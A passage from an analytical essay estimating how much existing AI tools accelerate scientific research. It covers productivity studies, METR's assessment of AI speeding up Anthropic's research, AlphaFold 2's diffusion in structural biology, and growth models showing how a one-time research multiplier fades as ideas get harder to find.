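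In 2026 Thomas Renault and his fellow economists Bergeaud and Bosquet objected that this method finds a gain even when AI has no effect. If an author posts one paper a month on average and a useless detector flags 30% of papers at random, the months before "adoption" by definition contain no flagged papers. Such months tend to have fewer papers, averaging 0.7 instead of one. After adoption, the count includes both flagged and unflagged papers, so the average returns to one. The author appears 43% more productive, although the author's actual rate of posting hasn't changed.

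The size of this error depends only on the share of papers the detector flags. If the share is p, the apparent gain is a factor of 1/(1 − p). Renault and colleagues confirmed this by flagging papers at random and repeating the same analysis. The supposed benefit of AI grew with the flagging rate.

In *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the error but argue that it is too small to explain their finding. They re-estimated the association in several ways that either remove the error or allow for it. Where the table gives two figures, the first uses a loose threshold for calling an abstract AI-written and the second uses a strict one.

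| Comparison | Extra output linked to AI use |
|---|---|
| AI detector against a random flag used equally often | 13% and 20% |
| Early 2024 against early 2022, for authors flagged in 2023 | 17% and 25% |
| AI users against similar authors with no flagged papers so far | 7% |

The evidence for a real association is stronger at the strict threshold. There the detector flagged 5.4% of papers, which would produce a false gain of about 6%, less than the 20% association that remained. At the loose threshold, it flagged 14.7% of papers, which would produce a false gain of about 17%, more than the 13% that remained. Kusumegi and colleagues argue that their random flag overstates the error, because prolific authors are more likely both to use AI and to be flagged at random. They also ran most of the new tests on data from before ChatGPT and found no effect.

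The before-and-after comparison has no control group, so anything else that raised output between 2022 and 2024 would be counted as a benefit of AI. The 7% figure is deliberately cautious, because some of the comparison authors took up AI later and any benefit they got from it would shrink the measured difference. The reply makes it likely that authors who use AI post more papers, but the difference is probably closer to 7% to 25% than to 36% to 60%.

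Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that AI causes the difference, since a scientist may take up AI because they expect to write a lot that year. The Anthropic trial gives some idea of how much this could matter. Faisal reports that the 248 early adopters posted 27% more papers than the others, and their papers scored higher for quality. When a lottery decided who got the tool, the increase was 3.5%. Early adopters had used agents for longer and probably more heavily, so the two figures don't measure exactly the same thing. Still, a good part of the 27% may reflect who the early adopters were.

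### More papers and more progress

Even if AI causes scientists to publish more, knowledge may not grow at the same rate. The main argument for this is Narayanan and Kapoor's production-progress paradox, which is that the number of papers has multiplied without a matching rise in breakthroughs. If a shortage of papers had been holding science back, the extra papers should have helped more than they did. The limit must then be something else, perhaps how much scientists can read, and making papers easier to produce would only make good work harder to find.

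Recent publication data give this argument some support. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) analysed papers and abstracts from arXiv and found that the number of papers had grown fastest in AI itself. Papers did not contain more figures, tables or theorems than before, and mathematical papers had no fewer errors in their theorems. Output per author had risen since late 2022, but mostly because teams had grown. If two people each write one paper and list each other as co-authors, each is credited with two papers, although the total number of papers is still two.

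Experts' time for checking papers is limited too. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, reviewed 230 publications and institutional records and concluded that trustworthy evaluation is now the bottleneck in scholarly publishing. AI can produce manuscripts and even reviews in bulk, but checking that a result is sound and new still takes a lot of expert time. Software companies have a similar problem with code review, but they can tell their engineers to spend more time on it, while journals mostly depend on volunteers.

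AI may also draw scientists towards the same subjects. Hao and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) found that scientists who use AI publish more, receive more citations and lead projects earlier in their careers, while the range of topics that scientists study collectively becomes narrower. Ding, Lawson and Shapira, in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), describe this as a tension between individual gains and the creativity of science as a whole. A chemist benefits from moving to a problem with plenty of data, where AI works best, but if thousands of chemists do the same, fewer are left to explore problems with little data.

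A narrower range of topics isn't necessarily bad. If AI makes some problems much easier to solve, scientists should spend more time on them. Narrowing does harm if the neglected topics would have led to important discoveries, and we can't learn that by counting topics. The individual gains are open to the same doubt as Kusumegi's, because ambitious scientists may be more likely both to adopt AI and to succeed.

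The best answer to Narayanan and Kapoor is that the historical record they cite has another explanation. Suppose a field publishes ten times as many papers as before but makes breakthroughs at the same rate. The extra papers may be worthless, or each breakthrough may now require ten times as much work because the easier ones are gone. In the second case, the extra research kept progress from slowing, and AI would speed progress up if it reduced the work of doing the research and not just of writing it up. The tasks in the coding trial, such as cleaning data and checking results, were at least part of the research itself.

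Counting discoveries instead of papers avoids some of this ambiguity. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note from METR, plots public records of discoveries in several areas. Discovery has accelerated sharply for software security flaws and somewhat for mathematical results, with no dramatic change for optimisations such as faster algorithms. METR describes these as very loose observations, and AI companies may have made discoveries that they haven't published. But a working attack on a program is a real finding whether or not anyone has time to read a paper about it, so AI is producing more than text, at least where results are easy to check.

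Ding and colleagues also studied originality, comparing papers that used AI with others in a sample of over a million publications from 2004 to 2024. They counted a paper as creative if it was both novel and highly cited. Papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth by this measure. Citations are an imperfect guide to usefulness, particularly when AI is fashionable. Much of the AI used in those years was also older machine learning, not chatbots.

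In that study, scientists who applied existing AI models as tools tended to combine known ideas in unusual ways, while those who adapted a model to their own field introduced more new concepts and had the highest impact. Adapting a model usually means fine-tuning it, so a total freeze would stop most of this work, but a frontier freeze would not. If adapting models caused these differences, the choice between the two freezes would affect the originality of research as well as its speed.

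### AI research at Anthropic

AI research involves the least physical work of any field with a detailed assessment, because researchers write code, run it and read the results on a screen. The field should therefore show larger gains from AI than biology or materials science, and METR's study of Anthropic suggests that it does.

METR worked on the assessment for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team studied benchmark scores, computing power, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that most, but not all, of the team held this view, and that it applied to well-specified tasks. It is unclear how far the gains extend to open-ended work.

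The public part of the evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how test-task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Lorica adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow before late 2025, which may make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

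Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two in a private version of the same report, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In the private version, Anthropic also said the central estimate was more likely too high than too low. The agreement is only partly reassuring because METR relied on data from Anthropic and reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

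Factors other than AI may have contributed to the acceleration. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power, but one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. By October, METR's subjective estimate was that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. On that estimate, AI multiplied the pace by about 1.8 if the pace doubled, or by about 1.3 if it rose by a factor of only 1.4. These figures understate AI's full effect, because Anthropic's staff already had some help from AI in the earlier period.

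The task model's multiplier for computer science, about 1.5 after allowing for equipment costs, falls within the range of 1.3 to 1.8. This supports the model only weakly, because points on a benchmark index are not the same as progress per dollar. Anthropic's researchers also use models unavailable outside the company, and few workplaces are likely to be better at using them. Computer scientists elsewhere would probably gain less from frozen public models, at least at first.

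The staff's own estimates were much higher. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and surveys of hours saved in other fields are similarly weak. But individuals can work much faster while overall progress speeds up only modestly. For example, someone who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run to finish. In Jones's model, if θ is −1 and nobody shifts effort between tasks, making 55% of the work 12 times as fast would only double the rate of progress.

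The interviews also help explain why AI research may gain more than laboratory science. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Much of the work of testing an idea was writing code, which AI does well. In biology, the same tools would mostly add to the backlog of untested ideas.

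METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In Cotra's naive extrapolation, compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. A capability freeze would prevent that, so frozen tools would not go on delivering the speed-up in AI research. The speed-up matters for the estimate here as an example of what current AI can do for a field with hardly any physical work.

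### How much of the modelled gain has appeared

Randomised evidence so far covers only the early steps of research. Social scientists with a coding agent do more of their data work with AI and start 14% more projects, but no randomised trial has shown that they finish more or better research. The rise in project starts is therefore not a research multiplier of 1.14, since unfinished projects use time and money without adding to progress.

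Faster progress has appeared mainly where computers can check results quickly, as in the search for software flaws, parts of mathematics and AI research. The evidence in these fields comes from trends and expert judgment, not experiments, and some of it depends on AI models that most scientists can't use.

No one has tested the modelled multiplier of 1.2 to 1.4 for laboratory sciences. The coding trial enrolled only social scientists, and the preprint experiment measured revisions rather than discoveries. Only one well-known study seemed to show AI raising the rate of discovery in a working laboratory, and that study, set at a materials company, was later discredited. A fair test would give AI to randomly chosen laboratories and compare their experimental results with those of other laboratories over several years.

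## How far existing AI tools have spread among scientists

The multiplier of 1.2 to 1.4 for laboratory sciences is based on nearly full use of today's tools, and scientists already have part of that gain. If AI stopped improving, only the rest of the gain would speed up research further, as the tools spread.

AI use can spread among scientists in three ways. Scientists who don't use AI can start. Those who use it for one task, such as polishing their English, can use it for others, such as statistics. Laboratories can also choose problems and plan whole projects to suit what the tools do well. A scientist can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, but redesigning a project may require new staff, equipment and funding.

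### New users

Aiken et al. (2026) cite a global survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools in their work in 2025, up from 37% in 2024. New tools tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once most people have adopted them. A standard S-curve through those two figures passes 90% towards the end of 2027, but two points can't show that adoption follows such a curve. Models were also improving fast in those years, which gave people a new reason to try them every few months, and a freeze would remove that reason.

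Regular use may be less common worldwide than surveys imply. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) reports that about 1.3 million people a week ask ChatGPT about advanced science or mathematics. OpenAI also cites a UNESCO figure that scientists make up about 0.1% of the world's population, or roughly 8 million people. Even if all 1.3 million were scientists, they would be only about a sixth of the profession, and many are students or engineers. The count covers only ChatGPT early in the year, and other scientists use Claude, Gemini or Chinese models, but many more scientists could still start using AI.

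The broadest study, by Codreanu and colleagues at Google, combined about 15 million anonymised interactions with Gemini, citation records for more than 2,600 specialised models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Scientific occupations accounted for a larger share of Gemini use than of employment, and nearly half of the surveyed scientists used some form of AI every day.

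Biologists used specialised AI models about as much as coding assistants. The two kinds of AI mostly do different jobs, so a biologist who has adopted only one can still gain most of the benefit of the other.

### New tasks for present users

Many scientists who count as AI users use it for only a narrow part of their work. In Liao and colleagues' ChatGPT study, reading and learning (28%) and writing and communication (27%) made up over half of the average scientist's messages, according to *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西.

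Shares of messages are a poor measure of value because one request to a coding agent can replace an afternoon's work, while a chat about a paper may take twenty messages. Liao's team also surveyed 251 participants, who estimated that work of the same quality would take 1.9 times as long without AI. The ratio was lowest for research administration, at 1.35, and highest for writing research software, at 2.83, so a scientist who uses AI to read papers but not to write code may be missing its largest benefit.

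Those ratios are probably too high. The participants had signed up for a programme that offers scientists free AI. 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, cites Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who thinks people are bad at judging their own productivity and AI enthusiasts are even worse.

Scientists in Google's survey said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of this time back into research. If AI makes work 1.9 times as fast, saving seven hours takes about eight hours of AI-assisted work, or around a sixth of a 45-hour week. The two groups of scientists differ, so this is a rough match, but it implies that the typical scientist still does most of their work without AI.

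Checking AI's output reduces the time it saves. Codreanu's respondents reported spending substantial time verifying it, and 45.4% of OpenAI's respondents named checking and correcting as a difficulty, more than named any other. Liao and colleagues found that scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed greater expertise. If the seven-hour saving doesn't subtract checking time, and each saved hour requires twelve minutes of checking, the true saving is 5.6 hours.

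About 41% of the scientists in Google's survey said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said that it had shrunk. Respondents also reported leaning towards safer questions. As more scientists adopt AI, the backlog will probably grow further unless laboratories hire more people to run experiments.

### The gain still unused

Judging by these surveys, scientists already get roughly a third to a half of the time savings that today's AI could provide. Someone who works 45 hours a week and saves seven would need 52 hours without AI, so AI has removed about 13% of the work. Anthropic estimates that today's models could take over 27% to 38% of research hours.

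The estimate depends heavily on which hours people had in mind. Researchers spend about 37% of their time on research itself, or 19 of the 52 hours. If all seven saved hours came from those 19, AI would already be doing 37% of research work, and almost nothing would be left to gain. That is hard to believe when more than half of the surveyed scientists don't use AI every day. Some of the saving surely comes from emails, teaching and grant applications.

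In Anthropic's randomised trial, between 40% and 48% of social scientists without the free plan used AI for each of the three data tasks, if the early adopters it set aside are all counted as users. Many of these users presumably use AI for only part of each task.

It therefore seems fair to guess that scientists already have a third to a half of the possible gain from existing AI tools. If full use would speed up a laboratory science by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4, a further speed-up of about 9% to 24% remains.

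### Projects designed around the tool

That range assumes that scientists keep doing the same mix of tasks, but they could gain more by choosing different projects. The biochemist Andrea Pauli had long studied how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish. Pauli's laboratory knew that a protein on the egg called Bouncer was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold 2 then predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction (Hill and Stein, 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*). The prediction led the team to propose that three sperm proteins, including Tmem81, form a complex that binds Bouncer. Experiments confirmed the idea, and the paper appeared in 2024, three years after AlphaFold 2's predictions became public.

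Scientists who redesign their work around general models mostly hand longer stretches of it to AI. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, the computational biologist Natasha Latysheva describes turning parts of her research process into "skills", or reusable instructions for an AI agent. She expects scientists to start the day by reviewing what their agents did overnight.

A minority of users already work this way. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. More than 10% of its users ran three or more agents at once in a given week, and 26.6% used skills. Inside OpenAI, nearly everyone used it, and the median researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. Adoption was lower and more uneven elsewhere.

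The gap between OpenAI and everyone else gives some idea of how much further AI use could spread, but it is a poor measure of how much science would gain, because more text and code don't necessarily lead to more results. The models also improved over those seven months, so some of the growth came from progress that a freeze would stop.

### Structural biology since AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 is the best guide to how an AI tool spreads once it stops improving, because the model hardly changed for nearly three years after its release. Google DeepMind published its code and 365,000 predicted protein structures in July 2021, and over 200 million a year later. The predictions were free, whereas solving one structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. AlphaFold 3 followed in 2024, and according to Scientific American, DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs has since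 built a stronger system that it keeps private. Most of the data below predate these newer models.

Direct use of AlphaFold 2 spread quickly and then levelled off. In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) traced it through citations in papers reporting new experimental structures. By 2024, 20.5% of new structures were reported in papers that cited AlphaFold 2. Growth had slowed by then, and an S-curve fitted to the first 18 months was enough to predict the level at which it would flatten.

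The figure is only a fifth because many structural biologists had little need for AlphaFold. In X-ray crystallography, researchers usually interpret their data by starting from the known structure of a similar protein. Hill and Stein found that among those who reported their starting point, only about 10% used an AlphaFold prediction when a similar structure existed, compared with over half when none did. A tool that has stopped improving can therefore reach most of the people it helps within three years, even if only a small share of the whole field uses it.

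#### What changed and what didn't

Laboratories went on solving protein structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before AlphaFold. Its predictions are often not good enough to replace experiments. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 proteins in which roughly 10% of the building blocks that AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of place. AlphaFold also typically predicts a protein's default shape, while drug designers want to know its shape with a drug attached. Structural biologists may also prefer to keep doing what they are trained to do.

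The larger effect was on biologists who use structures but don't solve them. Before AlphaFold, only about 8% of the proteins in the main curated database had an experimental structure. Hill and Stein compared research on these proteins with research on the rest, for which AlphaFold's predictions were new information. Papers about the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to the others, and by 35% to 40% by 2024. Research on how proteins function increased first, and research on their role in disease picked up only around 2023.

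The 16% to 25% increase was in papers on unsolved proteins, which accounted for only about 40% to 55% of the total because solved proteins had 9 to 18 times as many papers each. If every extra paper was a net addition, protein research grew by roughly 6% to 14%. But some of the extra work may have replaced work on other proteins. If all of it did, protein research didn't grow at all, although biologists may have switched to more valuable questions.

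Early drug research showed no such shift. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether candidate drugs bind to particular proteins, and found no significant move towards previously unsolved proteins in three years. The estimate is noisy and leaves out the many tests that drug companies never publish. New medicines could hardly have appeared yet anyway, because development usually takes 10 to 15 years.

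Hill and Stein doubt that biologists had already solved the structures of all the proteins that matter for medicine, because an American government programme estimated that drugs could target as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of them. They think it more likely that a structure alone isn't enough to start developing a drug. Before a company spends money on a protein, someone has to show in cells and animals what it does and how it contributes to a disease. The recent rise in disease research may be the start of that work, in which case drug research could follow some years later.

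#### Safer or bolder questions

Researchers disagree about whether AlphaFold drew experiments towards familiar proteins or away from them. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) compared proteins that AlphaFold predicts well with those it predicts badly. For a fully covered protein, new experimental structures rose by 41%, and follow-up structures of proteins already in the archive rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins did not rise, and the proteins solved for the first time were mostly close relatives of ones already solved. These results fit Gans's earlier model, in which AI that fills moderate gaps leads scientists to less ambitious questions.

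Their 41% is compatible with Hill and Stein's flat total because it is a comparison between proteins. Laboratories could produce that difference by switching from badly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones, without running more experiments overall.

The conflict with Sun's team is harder to resolve. They found that the share of novel proteins among new structures had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year but stopped falling after AlphaFold's release. By late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the old trend, mainly because of papers that cited AlphaFold. Part of the disagreement may come from definitions. Sun's team counts a protein as novel if no earlier structure shares about 70% of its sequence. A protein that is 60% identical to a solved one would therefore qualify, but Mohnen and Gans would place it fairly close to existing knowledge. Mohnen and Gans also control for more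 of the differences between proteins, whereas the break in trend that Sun's team found could have causes other than AlphaFold.

Other work gives each side some support. Google DeepMind (2025) cites an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab in which researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more novel structures, though ambitious researchers may be more likely to use it. Hill and Stein describe a 2026 paper in which Qian found that structural biologists moved away from proteins that AlphaFold predicts well, especially those of little interest to other scientists. So AlphaFold replaced some experiments, but too few to lower the total number.

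Some laboratories also changed whom they hired. Cavalli's *Responding to Advances in AI* studied academic groups that competed against the first AlphaFold in a 2018 protein-prediction contest. According to Hill and Stein, groups led by life-science specialists responded by hiring more computer scientists. Such a change takes a few hiring rounds, and the groups that a new tool threatens most directly probably make it sooner than others.

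### The precedent of electric motors

Factories took much longer to benefit from electricity. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors supplied about 5% of the power in American factories in 1900 and about half around 1920. The big gains in productivity came in the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David attributed much of the delay to factory design. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. They gained far more once each machine had its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work.

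Scientists can adopt software without waiting for a building to wear out, so the four decades factories took to switch to electric motors is too long an estimate for most uses of AI. The comparison fits physical work better, because a biology department that wanted to test ten times as many hypotheses would need more benches, animal rooms and technicians, which it would replace about as slowly as a factory replaced its floor. Electric motors also got better and cheaper throughout those decades, whereas AI models that had stopped improving would only get cheaper.

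### How many years diffusion would take

The evidence supports a different range for each margin. The years in the table are estimates of how long scientists would need to get most of the gain after AI stopped improving.

| Margin | Main evidence | Years |
|---|---|---|
| New users | Growth from 37% to 58% of researchers in a year | 1 to 3 |
| New tasks for present users | AlphaFold 2's direct use levelled off after about three years | 3 to 6 |
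| Redesigned projects | Effects of AlphaFold 2 on other biology still growing after three years; factory electrification | 5 to 15 |

The use of AI for new tasks should spread somewhat more slowly than AlphaFold 2 did. AlphaFold 2 does one task, and anyone can look up its results in a free database. A general model can help with hundreds of tasks, and scientists have to learn by trial which ones it does reliably. In the survey that Aiken et al. cite, only 27% of researchers thought they had adequate training in AI tools. Cost is less of an obstacle, since OpenAI alone plans to give more than 200,000 researchers free access.

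Redesigning research projects around AI depends on slower cycles of funding and training. Research grants often run for three to five years, and a doctoral student who learns to plan projects around AI in 2027 may not lead a laboratory until the late 2030s. The multiplier of 1.2 to 1.4 mostly excludes gains from redesign because it counts only existing tasks that AI takes over. Those gains could push a field above that range, but there are too few examples to estimate by how much.

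As more scientists adopt the tools and users apply them to more tasks, most of the unused gain would probably arrive within three to eight years, with five as a central guess. Suppose a laboratory science now runs at 1.12 times its pace without AI and rises steadily to 1.3 over five years. Over those five years, it would make about as much progress as 6.05 years without AI, compared with 5.6 if use stopped spreading and 6.5 if everyone adopted the tools at once. The figure for the first year would be only about 1.14, so a one-year freeze would end before most of the unused gain had arrived.

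## Why a one-time gain in research productivity fades

If scientists get everything they can from today's AI tools, a laboratory science should run at about 1.2 to 1.4 times its pace without AI. That faster pace would probably not last, because the problems that remain after each discovery tend to be harder, and a field that works faster reaches them sooner. How quickly the gain fades depends on how fast research gets harder, which economists have estimated from the historical record.

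### More researchers for the same progress

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues compared progress in many fields with the amount of research behind it. (Benjamin Jones, who proposed the task model, is a different economist.) Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Maintaining that rate now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

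For most fields, research productivity was calculated as the yearly percentage improvement in something people want, divided by the effective number of researchers. That number is research spending divided by the wage of highly skilled workers.

The team measured progress in the whole American economy by total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers and machines can't explain, and progress in crops by yield per acre. The chip figures drew on the research budgets of more than 35 semiconductor companies. For drugs, the team counted new approvals instead of a percentage improvement, and approvals per unit of research effort fell fivefold between 1970 and 2014. For cancer and heart disease, it compared falling death rates with the number of scientific papers on each disease.

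To compare fields, the team also estimated β (beta), which measures how much harder research gets as the technology improves. Each time the technology doubles, research productivity halves if β is 1 and falls to an eighth if β is 3. The figures below come from the paper's *Online Appendix* (2019). The ranges cover different ways of adjusting for wages and, for single crops, different ways of counting research.

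| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.1% to −4.4% | 2.5 to 2.6 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −5.6% to −5.8% | 0.2 |
| US agriculture | 1970–2007 | −2.4% to −2.7% | 1.5 to 1.6 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | −5.0% to −8.9% | 3.7 to 6.4 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | −2.1% to −5.1% | 2.4 to 5.7 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | −2.4% to +2.4% | −1.8 to 1.8 |

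The paper's main estimate of β for the economy is higher, about 3, because it divides spending by the wages of college graduates. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, so those wages may understate how much pay for good researchers has risen. The appendix corrects for this in two ways, and β stays above 2 in both.

Research productivity fell faster each year for chips than for the economy as a whole, yet β for chips is only 0.2 because chips improved so much. Density doubled about twenty times over the period, and each doubling made further research about 13% less productive.

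Cotton is an exception to the paper's claim of decline "everywhere we look". Its research productivity rose when the team counted research on crop protection as well as on the plants themselves. The crop estimates are noisy, since yields also depend on weather and pests.

### Are percentages the right measure?

The most common objection to Bloom's measure is that constant percentage growth is an arbitrary standard. An essay in an OECD book on science policy illustrates this with American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year. Because yields grew from about 100 bushels to 150, the growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1.0%. By Bloom's measure ideas became harder to find, even though the annual gain in bushels did not slow. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an early draft, also questioned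 this benchmark.

The choice of measure matters less once β is in the model. Constant research yields constant absolute gains when β equals 1. If AI raised the research multiplier to 1.4 in that case, yields would rise by 2.1 bushels a year instead of 1.5 for as long as the multiplier lasted, although the percentage growth rate would gradually fall. When β is above 1, the absolute gains shrink too. The estimates for corn are well above 1, mainly because Bloom's team counted research on corn, which grew, whereas the OECD example uses agricultural research as a whole.

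The science blog Nintil points out that the chip result depends on which companies one includes, and that including Intel makes productivity fall much more sharply. Intel may have become worse at research without chips becoming harder to improve. Bloom's baseline is near the middle of the alternatives the team tried, so Intel alone probably doesn't explain the decline, but the exact rate of decline is uncertain.

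*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) poses a more serious challenge. Bloom's method infers the supply of ideas from growth, so anything else that slows growth, such as regulation or weaker competition, looks like a shortage of ideas. Fort's team measured ideas separately by linking patents to census records for all American private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. They found the same divergence as Bloom, with research inputs tripling while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. But patents per dollar of research rose, and so did two measures that give more weight to important patents.

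Extra research spending also seemed to yield more patents than before. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research budget by 10% later got about 2.6% more patents. By 2016 the figure was 4.8%. The link between a firm's patents and its growth did not weaken, but the growth associated with other factors fell, especially after 2002. Those factors include changes in employment and conditions common to all firms.

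If Fort's team is right, a one-time boost from AI might permanently raise the flow of ideas. But patents represent advances of different sizes, and much of the important patenting moved to other industries during those decades. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% to 12%, while firms in information, management and professional services gained. The finding may therefore describe software better than drugs or materials. Fort's team also suggests that firms may now benefit less from each other's ideas. Extra ideas would then add less to growth, and someone waiting for a cheaper battery would notice much the same effect as if ideas had become harder to find.

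Some of the measured decline may come from a change in who does research. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), cited by Fort and colleagues, argue that when research expands, it draws in people less suited to it, which lowers average productivity for a time. AI tools wouldn't have this effect, so a gain from AI would fade more slowly than β suggests. But Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that inventors made their first invention later in life and worked in larger teams as knowledge accumulated. This is more direct evidence that research gets harder, since it doesn't depend on growth statistics.

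Bloom's approach seems the better guide for fields where people care about a physical outcome, because it measures that outcome directly. A β of 3 is a reasonable starting point for the economy as a whole, though it could easily be 2 or lower.

### What happens after the jump

The usual growth equation shows how the gain fades:

Ȧ/A = a · m · S · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, such as crop yield or the economy's productivity, and Ȧ/A is its yearly growth rate. S is research effort, m is the research multiplier and a is a constant. As A rises, the last term shrinks, so the same effort produces less growth. With m fixed, growth stays steady only if S rises fast enough to compensate. If β is 3 and normal growth is 1.8% a year, research effort has to grow by 5.4% a year.

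Suppose m jumps from 1 to 1.4 and stays there, while effort keeps growing as before. The 1.4 is the task model's rounded multiplier for biology and materials science, before allowing for equipment costs. Growth immediately rises to 1.4 times 1.8%, or about 2.5%. But technology is then more advanced than it would have been, which makes further progress harder, so growth starts to fall.

Growth stops falling when technology, A, is far enough above its old path to cancel the multiplier, m. With m at 1.4, that happens when A^β is 1.4 times what it would have been, so A is higher by a factor of m^(1/β). If β is 3, this factor is the cube root of 1.4, or about 1.12. Growth is then back at 1.8%, and technology stays about 12% above its old path, which is equal to about six years of ordinary progress.

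| Years after the jump | Growth rate | Technology above old path | Years ahead of old path | Years ahead if the gain never faded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.7% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 2.3% | 3.1% | 1.7 | 2 |
| 10 | 2.2% | 5.3% | 2.9 | 4 |
| 20 | 2.0% | 8.1% | 4.3 | 8 |
| 50 | 1.8% | 11.2% | 5.9 | 20 |

Half of the extra growth is gone after about ten years. A common shortcut, dividing 0.69 by the growth rate of effort, gives 13 years, but it is accurate only for small multipliers or for the later part of the decline. Either way, fading hardly matters in the first few years, so someone estimating the effect of a two-year freeze can ignore it. Over twenty years, it removes almost half of the gain.

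Over very long periods, it matters a great deal whether the extra growth lasts. In Benjamin Jones's illustration of "economically meaningful AI", growth that stays 1.44 times as fast for 150 years leaves people more than three times as rich as otherwise. If β is 3 and the extra growth fades, technology ends up only about 13% higher. Citing Bloom's evidence, Jones also notes that a surge in AI capabilities probably affects growth more at first than in the long run.

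All of this assumes that research effort keeps growing. If a field's staff and budget stayed constant instead, its progress would slow with or without AI, but a multiplier of 1.4 would let it do fourteen years' worth of research in every ten, indefinitely. After thirty years it would be where it would otherwise have been after forty-two. The gain measured in years fades only when effort is growing, because each later year of ordinary progress then contains more research, so the same amount of extra work equals fewer years of it.

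### Fields where research gets harder slowly

The same multiplier raises the level of technology much more when β is low. For chips, β is about 0.2, so a multiplier of 1.4 would eventually raise density by a factor of 1.4⁵, or more than 5. At first, density would double every 17 months instead of every 24.

Even so, the industry would end up only about five years ahead, because chips normally improve more than fivefold in five years. The extra growth would fall by half in about eight years, sooner than in the economy-wide example. So a low β alone doesn't make a one-time gain last.

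The gain lasts longer when β is low and research effort grows slowly. A field with a β of 0.5 that improves by 1.8% a year needs its research effort to grow by only 0.9% a year to keep up that pace. A multiplier of 1.4 would take about 60 years to lose half of its effect on growth, and the technology would end up at nearly twice the level it would otherwise have reached, or about 37 years ahead. After ten years, however, it would be less than four years ahead, only about one year more than the economy in the main example. For the lengths of freeze that people usually discuss, uncertainty about β therefore matters less than uncertainty about m.

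### How 1.4 compares with past growth in research

In the equation, a multiplier of 1.4 has the same effect as 40% more researchers. The eventual lead in years is therefore the time research effort would normally take to grow by 40%. Past growth rates give a rough estimate of that time.

| Research effort | Growth | Yearly rate | Years to grow by 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip research, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 6.7% | 5 |
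| Researchers in OECD countries, 1981–2015 | 3.4-fold | 3.6% | 9 |
| The same plus China and Russia, 1994–2015 | 1.9-fold | 3.1% | 11 |
| Research spending by US firms, from 1977 | 3-fold in about 40 years | 2.7% | 12 |

The chip figure comes from the main Bloom paper, the two researcher counts from its appendix, and the spending figure from Fort and colleagues. The yearly rates are calculated from these totals.

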